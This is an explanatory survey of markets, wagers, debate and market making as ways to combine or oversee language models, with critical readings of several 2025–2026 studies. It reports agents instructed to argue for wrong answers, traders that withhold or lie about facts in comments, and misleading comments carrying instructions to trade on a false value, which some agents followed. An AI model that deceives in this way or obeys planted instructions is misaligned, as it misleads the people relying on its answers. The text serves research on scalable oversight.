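*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling bets using evidence that the traders submit. If the question is which of two models is better at a task, traders can submit test questions with answers, and a language model checks them. Once the market has a set number of items, it calculates the share that supports each option and draws the winner at random, with better-supported options more likely to win. The random draw limits how much a trader can change the result by holding back evidence, but it also means the worse-supported option sometimes wins.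 The result still depends on the model that checks the evidence.

The simplest option is to drop payment and treat stakes or prices as messages between agents, as one two-model procedure does. Without payment, the proofs that agents do best by reporting honestly no longer apply.

### What payment means to a language model

The proofs also assume that an agent tries to earn as much as possible. WALLA's networks do so because they were trained using their payouts. An ordinary language model is only told in its prompt that it will win or lose coins, and winning or losing them doesn't change anything in the model.

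*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether such a prompt has any effect. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs, they also started with a million fictional coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. In all runs, they received the results after each round of 25 questions.

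Predictions with stakes were right 81.5% of the time and those without 79.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that betting made the models' confidence visible without making them much more accurate. The pilot doesn't show that betting reveals more about confidence than asking the models directly would, because the runs without stakes collected yes/no predictions but no probabilities.

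The task also made some bets very safe. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered only 22% and 38% correctly. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, more often than the predictors were. Large stakes may therefore mainly show that a predictor had recognized a strong model.

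The predictors also did not bet as the payment rule encourages. To win the most coins on average at even odds, a predictor should bet the maximum on its surest predictions until its budget runs out, and the minimum on the rest. The predictors instead bet many intermediate amounts. They may have been imitating how careful people bet. Such stakes are useful as a signal, but they do not result from the incentive. In three runs, a predictor also staked slightly more than it had, so a program should enforce the budget.

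*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested a more basic requirement, whether models can accurately estimate their own chances of success. Its markets assign tasks to models instead of combining their answers, but a sensible bid depends on such an estimate just as a sensible wager does. Six models estimated their probability of success before attempting 93 software repairs. A program then turned each estimate into a bid, the lowest payment at which the model would break even on average, given a $2 penalty for failure. A model won the task if its bid was below a random limit between $0 and $1.

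| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Three of the models were equally successful, yet one won 85% of its auctions and another won 5%. They differed because the bidding formula gives a lower bid to a model that states a higher chance of success. Leaving out the cost of tokens, a model that states a 92.9% chance bids $0.15, while one that states 63.2% bids $1.16, which is above the highest possible limit. If both stated the true rate of 80.6%, both would bid $0.48. Only the two Claude models forecast better than they would have by always stating their average success rate.

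The models also badly underestimated how many tokens they would use. GPT-5.2 predicted about 2,900 tokens per task and used about 25,000. When the researchers gave each model its past success rate and usual errors, the average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, but average auction profits hardly changed. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge themselves better.

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid against one another for 50 tasks. The models completed 23 tasks this way, and 27 when a single model assigned the tasks instead. Gemini's overconfident bids won it many tasks that other models were better placed to do. When the bidders received information about their past performance, they completed 28. However, they had completed 29 in an earlier run of the original market, so differences of a few tasks may be due to chance.

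## A market maker and one trader

Most of the payments described so far depend on knowing the right answer. In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed basing them on a person's final opinion instead. One model predicts what the person will believe after hearing the arguments, and a second model looks for arguments that would prove the prediction wrong. Like staged debate, the method is meant to help people get reliable answers from models more knowledgeable than themselves.

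### How the proposal works

Hubinger calls the predicting model a market maker, because it always quotes a probability, and the arguing model acts as a trader. For a yes/no question, training works like this:

1. The market maker predicts the probability that the person will give to Yes at the end.
2. The trader writes the text that would move the person furthest from that prediction, in either direction.
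3. The market maker reads the text and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing or the exchange reaches a set length.
4. The person reads all the arguments and states a final probability.
5. Training penalizes the market maker for the gap between each prediction and the person's final probability. It rewards the trader for how far each argument moved the market maker's next prediction.

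Suppose the market maker predicts 0.60, then 0.85, then 0.70, and the person ends at 0.70. The trader earns 0.25 for its first argument and 0.15 for its second. The market maker's first two predictions missed by 0.10 and 0.15. With more training, the market maker should start closer to 0.70, which leaves the trader less to gain.

After training, developers discard the trader and keep the market maker, which should predict straight away what the person would conclude after a full exchange. For open-ended questions, the market maker predicts how likely the person is to write each possible answer.

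### Why the prediction might settle

In Hubinger's analogy, a gambler bets in a market on an event they can influence. If the price of Yes is 0.60 and the gambler can raise the true probability to 0.90, each dollar spent on Yes earns an average profit of 0.90/0.60 − 1, or 50 cents. If the gambler can lower it to 0.30, each dollar spent on No earns 0.70/0.40 − 1, or 75 cents. Moving the probability away from the price in either direction is profitable, and moving it further in that direction earns more.

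A stable price therefore suggests that no such move is left. The price already reflects everything gamblers could do to influence the event, even if they have not done it. In the proposal, the event is the person's final belief and the gambler's actions are arguments, so the prediction should settle where no further argument would change the person's mind.

For example, a misleading statistic might raise the person's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 until a simple rebuttal brings it back to 0.5. A well-trained market maker would expect the rebuttal and stay near 0.5 when it read the statistic, so the trader would gain nothing by citing it.

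This reasoning requires a myopic trader, which considers only the reward for its current argument. Katja Grace had earlier suggested rewarding a liar whenever new information changes the listener's mind. Paul Christiano objected that the liar could get more reward by releasing the information in tiny pieces. A myopic trader has no reason to save anything for later, so it should immediately reveal everything that supports the direction it has chosen.

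### Comparison with debate

Hubinger argues that staged debate shows the judge only the two most convincing positions, while a trader can raise any argument that would change the prediction. The final prediction should therefore be closer to what the judge would believe after considering everything.

He also expects myopia to be easier to check in market making than in debate. A debater has to plan several turns ahead to win, so an overseer must check whether its plans extend beyond the current debate. A trader should not plan ahead at all, so the overseer can treat any sign of planning as a warning.

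Both methods can use cross-examination. In market making, the trader could question a saved copy of itself from an earlier step, find a contradiction and earn a reward for exposing the lie. But Hubinger accepts that either method can fail if people find some false argument more convincing than any true one. Cross-examining the trader also does not stop the market maker from deceiving people, so he proposes a separate check on that model.

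### Objections and replies

A commenter on the post argued that market making could handle fewer questions than debate. Suppose a person must learn the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, one side states a subtotal for each half of the list and the other side picks the half it disputes. About ten such steps lead to a single number that the person can check. In market making, the person has no reason to believe the trader's subtotals, so the arguments must cover nearly the whole list.

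Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions. For example, if the task is to add 3, 5, 2 and 7, the market maker might predict 8 for the first pair, 9 for the second and 16 for the whole list. The trader can cite the 8 and the 9, and the person can check that they add up to 17. The trader can correct a wrong prediction for a pair in the same way, because the person can read single numbers directly. The trader can therefore overturn any prediction for the whole list except the correct one, 17.

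The commenter answered that this works because each claim rests on a smaller one. Otherwise the support can be circular. For example, the trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" with a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that with a prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger thought a person could in theory insist on smaller claims for any question a computer can answer, but the commenter doubted that people could do so in practice.

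Hubinger supported his side with proofs in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) updates the list of results. It places debate in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and market making in EXP, which includes all of PSPACE and may be larger. The proofs assume perfectly trained models and a person who reliably solves every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They describe the best possible outcome of training, so they are weak evidence about models people can build.

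The same commenter also doubted that the predictions would converge to the truth. Suppose 700 of 1,000 coins show heads, each argument reveals one coin, and the person counts every unseen coin as half a head. The person's estimate starts at 500 and is still between 495 and 505 after ten arguments. A market maker that predicts this estimate perfectly is therefore wrong by about 200 heads.

The trader also earns nothing once the market maker's predictions stop changing. It could keep earning by randomly choosing which coins to reveal, or whether to reveal any, so that the market maker could never predict the person's final estimate exactly. Hubinger replied that a trader who considers how its behavior affects the market maker is not myopic in his sense, because a myopic trader treats the market maker as fixed. The commenter asked how anyone would train a myopic trader. Hubinger suggested extra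 oversight during training but said it was unknown whether this would work.

Another reader asked about questions that take people much longer to settle than any in the training set. The reader's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger said he could not tell how a trained model would behave on such questions.

A later theoretical paper, *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), confirms that the method can settle on a wrong estimate. In its example, an event has a 10% probability. A persuasive claim raises the listener's estimate to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. If the listener pays for the immediate change in belief, a seller does best to offer the claim and leave out the context.

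To fix this, they wait until the exchange ends and then value each message using everything the listener has learned. Suppose the score is logarithmic and the listener's final belief is 20%. The claim alone, which moves the listener from 10% to 40%, is worth 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.05. The claim and the context together are worth 0.04, so someone who expects the context to come out will offer both.

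Costs can still prevent a correct argument from being made. In another of the paper's examples, an argument for the right choice costs little to make, but so does a misleading rebuttal, and answering that rebuttal costs a great deal. Nobody makes the first argument, because defending it would cost too much. The exchange ends when no further argument would earn more than it costs, even though one more might have changed the answer.

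### A test without training

The proposal led to little practical work. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that open models could play both roles, but did not implement the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, then ran a simplified version on 16 models and five sets of questions. Two copies of the same model take part:

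1. The market maker states a claim, its reasons and a probability between 0 and 1.
2. The trader reads these and writes a one-sentence argument meant to raise or lower the probability as much as possible.
3. The market maker reads all the arguments so far and gives a new claim, reasons and probability.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another, or until the market maker has given ten judgments.
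5. The researchers compare the accuracy of its last judgment with that of its first.

The test omits the main features of Hubinger's design because no person takes part and neither copy is trained. The market maker predicts the answer to the question rather than a person's final belief. Nothing penalizes it for being swayed by a bad argument, and the trader follows an instruction instead of earning a reward.

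The market here is also only an analogy. The agents have no shares, budgets or payouts, so they lack the incentive for honesty that the logarithmic market scoring rule provides. The procedure resembles a debate in which one agent answers and the other only argues.

An example prompt in the appendix shows a possible problem with the trader's instructions. The question is whether it was wrong to clean dishes with dishwashing liquid, and the market maker has set the probability of "wrong" at 0.0. The probability can't fall, so the trader can change it only by arguing that washing dishes this way is immoral. The prompt tells the trader not to make up information, but whenever the market maker is certain and right, the trader has to argue for the wrong answer to change the probability.

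### Results by model family

The table shows the average gain over the first judgment, in percentage points. Scruples contains ethical dilemmas from online forums, and the Justice part of ETHICS is about fairness.

| Test | GPT, 5 models | Qwen, 7 models | Llama, 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Scruples | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| ETHICS, Commonsense | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
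| ETHICS, Justice | −0.3 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 10%" is Qwen's average gain of 9.99 points on ETHICS Justice, where the other two families lost slightly. The paper reports −1.00 for GPT on that set, but this leaves out GPT-4.1-nano. With it included, the average for all five models is −0.31.

The change in accuracy for single models ranged from a loss of 3.46 points (Llama 8B on ETHICS Commonsense) to a gain of 20.08 points (Qwen 14B on ETHICS Justice). Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

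Outside the Qwen family, most of the gain comes from very few results. GPT-4.1-nano gained an average of 5.9 points across the five tests, while the other four GPT models averaged 0.1. Llama 70B gained 17.0 points on TruthfulQA, but the three smaller Llama models averaged 1.0 on that test.

Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. The Qwen results mostly fit this explanation. Average gains rose from almost zero for the 0.6B model to 14.0 points for the 8B model, then fell to 4.0 for the 32B model, although the 235B model gained 6.5. The results for the other families do not fit. In the Llama family, the largest model had the largest average gain. In the GPT family, it was GPT-4.1-nano, which the paper describes as lightweight.

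The paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gains are real. Suppose that on 500 questions the exchange corrected 28 answers and spoiled 23. Accuracy would rise by one point, but that difference of five questions could easily be due to chance, since the standard error is about seven questions. Qwen's gains of 18 to 20 points on ETHICS Justice are much harder to explain by chance. However, its first answers may have been unusually poor, and the table doesn't give their accuracy.

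### What a fairer baseline would test

The first judgment takes one model call. A full exchange takes at least five calls (three by the market maker and two by the trader) and at most 19. A fair comparison would give the same number of calls to a majority vote among independent answers. Such votes have matched or beaten debate in most equal-budget tests, and they might produce the same gains here.

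A second useful control would let the market maker revise its answer without a trader. Gho and colleagues attribute Qwen's larger gains partly to training that emphasizes step-by-step reasoning. If they are right, some of the benefit may come from the chance to reason again. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results for agents that reread only their own answers also suggest this.

However, three rounds of self-revision lowered a single agent's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 76.4% to 67.2% in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers. The trader may therefore have helped on TruthfulQA, but measuring how much would require a comparison on the same models and questions.

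### When the exchange stops

A slow drift in the market maker's probabilities can satisfy the stopping rule even when there is no agreement. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.39 and 0.48, they lie within 0.2 of one another, so the exchange ends with No slightly ahead, though one more step of the same size would have put Yes ahead. Any steady drift of up to 0.1 per judgment ends the exchange at the third judgment, the earliest it can stop.

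The limit of ten judgments can also affect the final answer. If every argument reverses the market maker's judgment, its probability might swing between 0.9 and 0.1 and never settle. Its final judgment would then be the opposite of its first, but would match it if the limit were nine. The paper does not report how often exchanges reached the limit or whether other thresholds gave similar results.

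Hubinger's design would also need a rule for when predictions have stopped changing. But training would reward its market maker for predicting where the exchange will end, so stopping early should matter less. An untrained market maker's prediction may only reflect how convincing the latest argument was to it.

### The comparison with debate and other limits

Gho and colleagues claim that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They provide no table or figure to support this, and the appendix covers only the computing resources, example prompts and plots of gain against model size. They also don't describe the debate procedure, so a reader can't tell how many rounds it had or who judged it. In the discussion, they describe market making as consistently more accurate, but in the conclusion they describe its accuracy as "equivalent or superior" and add that debate sometimes brought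 larger relative gains.

They acknowledge three limits. The market maker and the trader were always copies of one model, so the results may not carry over to pairs with different abilities or training. For the same reason, the trader probably shared many of the market maker's misconceptions. Finally, every test was a choice between two answers, one of which was known to be correct. They suggest that the market maker could give a probability for each of several answers, but they did not test this.

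The third limit is that they assumed both agents would act in good faith, although telling the trader to shift the probability as far as possible may encourage deceptive arguments. They expect the market maker to catch some of these by examining the trader's earlier arguments, but they did not test the market maker against a trader that was trying to mislead it.

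## Markets with several AI traders

In two sets of experiments from 2026, several agents with limited budgets bought shares at prices set by the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Begin and colleagues gave every trader the same question and no other information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave each trader a different part of the evidence.

### Ten copies of one model

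Begin and colleagues used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each starting with $100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, reduced to one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. Trading worked like this:

1. The ten agents trade one after another in random order, for three rounds.
2. On its turn, an agent sees the question and the current prices, picks an answer and states its confidence from 0 to 1.
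3. If the confidence is higher than the answer's price, a program buys shares for the agent. It spends a share of the agent's money equal to the gap between the two, up to 95%.
4. Agents keep their gains and losses for the next question, so accurate agents can bet more over a trial of 50 questions.

Suppose b is 100, the price is 0.50, and an agent states a probability of 0.90. With $100, the agent spends $40 and moves the price to 0.66. With $400, it spends $160 and moves the price to 0.90. With $1,000, it would push the price to 0.99, which is above its belief and lowers its expected profit. The betting rule is therefore only a rule of thumb, and the proof that the LMSR rewards honest trading does not apply to it.

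Adding traders did not make the market more accurate. The table shows results with honest agents only.

| Agents | Accuracy | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The paper's headline accuracy for ten agents is 67.6%. This group is described as ten honest agents in the text, but as nine honest agents and one misleading one in a table. Another run with ten honest agents scored 70.4%. The margins of error for ten agents are 3 to 6 points, so the market was about as accurate as a single agent, but it needed 30 model calls per question instead of one. The paper doesn't compare the market with a plain vote among the same agents.

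If ten agents each had a 70% chance of being right on each question and made independent mistakes, a majority vote among them would be right 90% of the time. These ten fell far short of that because their errors had a correlation of 0.70.

### Preference training and correlated errors

Part of this correlation comes from how developers train chat models, usually by fine-tuning on example replies and then applying preference training. Begin and colleagues studied one form of preference training, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely. They compared published models before and after DPO.

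| Model | Error correlation before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The increases are far larger than the margins of error. The Princeton result is the least informative, because that model was close to guessing before DPO, and guesses are only weakly correlated. The results for the two Tulu models are good evidence that preference training raises the correlation between copies of a model.

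Begin and colleagues conclude that markets will become more uniform as developers align their models more closely with human preferences, but their comparison doesn't show whether DPO makes models from different developers more likely to share mistakes. A higher correlation between runs of one model means only that the model repeats its answers more consistently. Reducing the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.0 to 0.3 also raised the correlation, from 0.54 to 0.85, and left accuracy about the same. Greater consistency can also accompany better answers, as it did for Tulu 3 70B, which gained ten points. After DPO, extra copies of a model add less, but each copy may be more accurate.

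Mixing models reduced the correlation most. Across four small models from different developers, the correlation averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. However, these correlations come from agents that answered alone, and the paper does not report the accuracy of a mixed market.

Giving the ten Llama agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Giving the agents different temperatures lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy fell to 66.0%.

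### Markets and debates with misleading agents

Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate among ten agents, some of which had instructions to work out the right answer and support the other one. They ran the market five times and the debate three times, using 50 questions in each run.

| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
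| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half of the agents were honest, and the market did better when most were misleading. Only the difference in the last row is clearly beyond the margins of error. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread through a debate faster than honest agents can correct them. Traders in the market see only prices, so a bad argument cannot persuade them directly.

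The misleading traders may also have been bad at misleading. If nine traders had reliably bet against the answer they believed, and the price had followed them, the market would have been right only about 30% of the time. It was right 59.6% of the time, so they must often have bet on the right answer. The error correlation between honest and misleading traders was also only −0.33, while a perfect reversal would have given about −0.70. The debate prompt, unlike the market prompt, told misleading agents to follow instructions exactly. Some of the market's advantage over debate may therefore come from having misleading agents who were less effective.

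In another version, misleading traders skipped a trade whenever the right answer's price was above 0.65. With eight of them and two honest traders, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues see this as a sign that the LMSR deters manipulation, because moving a price that already strongly favors one answer is expensive. However, the skipping rule used the answer key to block misleading bets whenever the right answer was clearly ahead, much like the ideal debate in which agents never give up a right answer. That probably explains why this market beat one with ten honest traders.

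### Three traders with different facts

In Galanis's markets, three traders bet on whether a company's profits will exceed one million. The answer depends on whether sales are strong in each of three countries, A, B and C, and each country has a 50% chance of strong sales. The traders privately learn some of these facts, and their combined facts always determine the answer. Each trader has £1,000, and they trade in a fixed order, one to three times each.

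The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and twelve teams of traders. The teams used eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. The task had four versions. The last column shows the price after each trader's first turn if everyone reasons perfectly and trades to their own belief.

| Version | What each trader learns | Rule for Yes | Strong countries | Right answer | Ideal prices |
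|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two strong | A, B, C | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One country | All three strong | A, B | No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | One country | All three strong | A, B, C | Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | The two other countries | Exactly two strong | A, B, C | No | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In the easy version, trader 1 knows that sales in A are strong. The answer is then Yes unless B and C are both weak, so trader 1 moves the price to 0.75. If A had been weak, the price would have been 0.25, so trader 2 can infer that A is strong. Trader 2 also knows that B is strong, so the answer must be Yes.

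The very hard version is a puzzle about what a trader would have done if the facts had been different:

1. Trader 1 sees that B and C are strong but doesn't know about A. If A is strong, all three are strong and the answer is No. If A is weak, exactly two are strong and the answer is Yes. Trader 1 sets the price at 0.50.
2. If B and C had both been weak, trader 1 would have known that the answer was No and set the price at 0. The price of 0.50 therefore tells everyone that at least one of B and C is strong.
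3. Trader 2 sees that A and C are strong but doesn't know about B, and so leaves the price at 0.50.
4. Trader 3 sees that A and B are strong and considers what would have happened if C were weak. Trader 2 would have seen a weak C and inferred from the first price that B was strong. With A and B strong and C weak, trader 2 would have been sure of Yes and raised the price to 1.
5. Trader 2 did not raise the price, so C must be strong. All three are strong, and trader 3 moves the price to 0.

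The price doesn't change between the first two trades, and trader 3 can infer the answer from that. The task is based on a well-known puzzle about three girls who can see one another's red hats but not their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none of their comments during trading suggested that they had recognized it.

### How much the traders learned from prices

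According to a theorem that Galanis adapts from earlier work, perfectly rational traders would bring the price to the truth in all four versions. The models brought it there much less often in the harder versions. Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with 576 markets among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is "right" if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth, and "badly wrong" if it was more than 0.9 away.

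| Version | Median probability of the right answer, January | Right, January | Right, April | Badly wrong, January | Badly wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 69.3% | 100.0% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The medium version is a weak test of learning from prices. Trader 3 always trades last and knows that sales in C are weak, which is enough to rule out Yes. The price therefore ends up right if trader 3 just bets on what it knows. The newer models always got this right, while the older ones failed in almost a third of the markets.

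The hard version is a better test, since any trader relying only on its own fact would give the right answer a probability of 0.25. The median of 0.73 suggests that the traders learned something from one another. But Galanis found that the weakest teams drifted toward a price of about 0.75 in both the hard version, where the right answer was Yes, and the very hard version, where it was No. Some of these teams' apparent success in the hard version may therefore reflect a habit of buying Yes.

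In the very hard version, the median market showed no gain from trading, because each trader's own facts already imply 0.50. The newer models were no more likely to find the answer, but they were less likely to be badly wrong. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of 0.50 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. People also struggle with this kind of reasoning. Galanis cites laboratory studies in which most people managed no more than two steps when reasoning about what others know. Models released since April may do better.

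Some traders also made the price harder for others to learn from. In one easy market, trader 1 correctly calculated a 75% chance of Yes, so it should have bought 110 shares. It bought 534 and drove the price to almost 1.00, reasoning that 0.995 was "still below" its belief of 0.75. It paid £465 for shares that were worth about £400 by its own estimate. The others could no longer tell that trader 1 was only 75% sure, and each bought another 500 shares. The answer happened to be Yes, but a price that high would have been just as misleading if B and C had been weak.

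Such trades were costly. If all the traders had reasoned and traded perfectly, they would have earned an average of £25 each. In the first wave, they lost an average of £46 each, and only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit.

### Comments, secrecy and longer trading

In half of the market setups, traders could post public comments. Three honest comments stating the facts would have settled any of the questions, but allowing comments had no detectable effect on accuracy. Longer trading had no detectable effect either. Both results are averages over all four versions, so they could hide a benefit that appears only in the hardest one. Galanis calculated that the experiment could probably have detected effects as small as 7% of the standard deviation of the markets' errors for comments, and about 17% for longer trading.

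The theory predicts that comments make no difference, because rational traders would find the truth from prices alone. That can't explain the result in the harder versions, where the traders often failed to find the truth. A more likely reason is that they didn't share their facts. In the easy market described above, trader 1 commented publicly that the chance of Yes was higher than the price implied, but didn't mention country A.

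Each trader also wrote private notes that only it could see on later turns. These averaged 83.5 words, compared with 40 for public comments. Length alone doesn't show that a trader is hiding something, so Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's facts, withheld them or lied about them. Withholding and lying were more common in the three harder versions than in the easy one.

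A trader in a market can benefit from keeping its facts secret, because revealing them too early lets the next trader profit from them. After its last trade, it has nothing to lose by revealing them, but traders 1 and 2 did not become clearly more open on their last turns. Openness increased in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end, even when round 6 was not the last. Galanis takes this as evidence that the models do not plan ahead, though trader 3 always trades in those rounds, so its position may explain part of the pattern.

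A further 1,728 markets tested whether traders would do better after reading a summary of the first wave's results. Those who read it were no more accurate, and they withheld facts or lied more often in their comments.

### Shared and separate information

The two experiments show different limits of trading. In the TruthfulQA markets, a price reflects only the judgments of other copies of the same model on the same question. No agent has evidence that the others lack, so trading can do little more than cancel out random errors, and copies with a correlation of 0.70 make few independent errors.

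In Galanis's markets, even copies of one model can learn from one another, because each has a fact that at least one other trader lacks. Their learning is limited by how well they can pass on those facts through prices. A trader must move the price to match its belief, and the others must work out which facts would have led to that price. A mistake in either step can lose the information.

Someone who controls all three agents could more simply put the three facts into one prompt, leaving only the strong countries to count. A market makes more sense when the agents' owners are unwilling to share their information. Luo and colleagues designed their wagering mechanism for that situation, in which an agent may have private information such as the output of its own tools.

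Shared information can also mislead all the traders at once, as Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They simulated trading in a single asset whose true value every agent could see. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random.

In another test, every agent also received eight comments saying the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price toward the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The misleading comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether the agents followed instructions.

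Ross and colleagues also measured how similarly seven models traded, after removing the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and value. The correlation was higher between more capable models. Averaging any number of these models could at best halve the variance of a single one, about the same reduction as averaging two independent agents. This suggests that the problem is not confined to the small models that Begin and colleagues tested. But the test of the link with capability treated the 21 pairs formed from seven models as independent observations, so it probably overstates how certain that link is.

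### Coordination without conversation

Models can also coordinate without either a price or a debate. In *From Debate to Equilibrium*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced a system called ECON, which works as follows:

1. A coordinator model reads the question and writes a short strategy of about 50 tokens, without giving the answer.
2. Three other models answer separately and do not see one another's replies.
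3. For each of them, a small trained network chooses the temperature and a penalty for repeating words.
4. The coordinator combines the three replies into one answer.

The small networks are meant to represent each model's beliefs about what the others will do. During training, they receive rewards for replies that perform well on the task, resemble the coordinator's final answer and contribute to the group's solution. The goal is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can expect to do better by changing only its own strategy, given its beliefs about the others. In practice, these beliefs affect only the two settings, so they can convey much less information than a price or a written argument.

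The table compares ECON with a three-round debate and a vote over 64 samples. All three used Llama 3.1 70B.

| Test | Debate | Vote | ECON | Debate tokens | Vote tokens | ECON tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 1,392 | 9,574 | 1,132 |
| GSM-Hard | 42.0% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 3,031 | 16,725 | 1,519 |
| MATH | 71.6% | 67.4% | 81.5% | 2,155 | 11,917 | 1,630 |

ECON was more accurate on every test and used fewer tokens. Its headline gain is 11.2% over other multi-agent methods, but the results section gives that figure as the gain over Tree of Thoughts, in which one model searches through possible lines of reasoning. The comparison is also uneven because ECON's networks were trained with rewards for good performance, while the debate and the vote used models without further training.

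Much of the gain seems to come from the coordinator's advice. Without the short strategy, ECON scored 71.4% on MATH, about the same as debate. A detailed strategy that included an answer raised this only to 72.3%. Training mattered too, since random rewards reduced the score to 62.7%. Xie and colleagues did not test a vote in which every sample received the same short strategy. That comparison would show how much the learned beliefs add.

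Letting the models see one another's full replies raised accuracy by only 1.1% and increased token use by 42.4%. As in the TruthfulQA markets, every agent had the same question and no private facts, so they had little information to exchange. With one coordinator, using more than four answering models also brought almost no further gain.

Xie and colleagues report that mixed groups did worse than groups of identical models, and suggest that different models reach an equilibrium less easily, but their figures are less consistent. Three copies of Llama 3.1 405B beat a mixed group on both tests, but the mixed group included weaker models. A mixed group of small models scored 3.5 points lower than three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Hard and 6.5 points higher on MATH.

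## What can be inspected and checked afterwards

A person who looked up the two settings that ECON's small networks choose would learn almost nothing about why the group's answer came out as it did. Methods differ in how much they let people examine afterwards, and three questions need separate answers:

- Can a person read how the answer arose? If so, the method is inspectable.
- Does the record show what in fact moved the agents? If so, the record is faithful.
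- Can someone check the answer without trusting the agents? If so, the answer is verifiable.

A debate between models leaves a readable transcript, which may or may not show why an agent changed its answer. If the question is 17 × 24, anyone with a calculator can verify the answer without reading the transcript. If the question is whether a merger will succeed, it may be years before anyone can verify the answer, even if the transcript is just as clear.

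### The record each method leaves

| Method | What a person can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Each agent's reasoning and the count | Whether the reasoning produced the answer |
| Debate | Every message, in order | Which message, if any, changed an agent's answer |
| Market | Every trade and price | Why each agent traded |
| Wager set from a model's internal state | Each prediction and wager | Why the wager was large or small |
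| Exchange of internal vectors | The question and the final answers | What the agents told one another |

Voting is the easiest of the three methods to retrace, because anyone can recount the votes and read the minority's reasons. A debate transcript also shows when each agent changed its answer.

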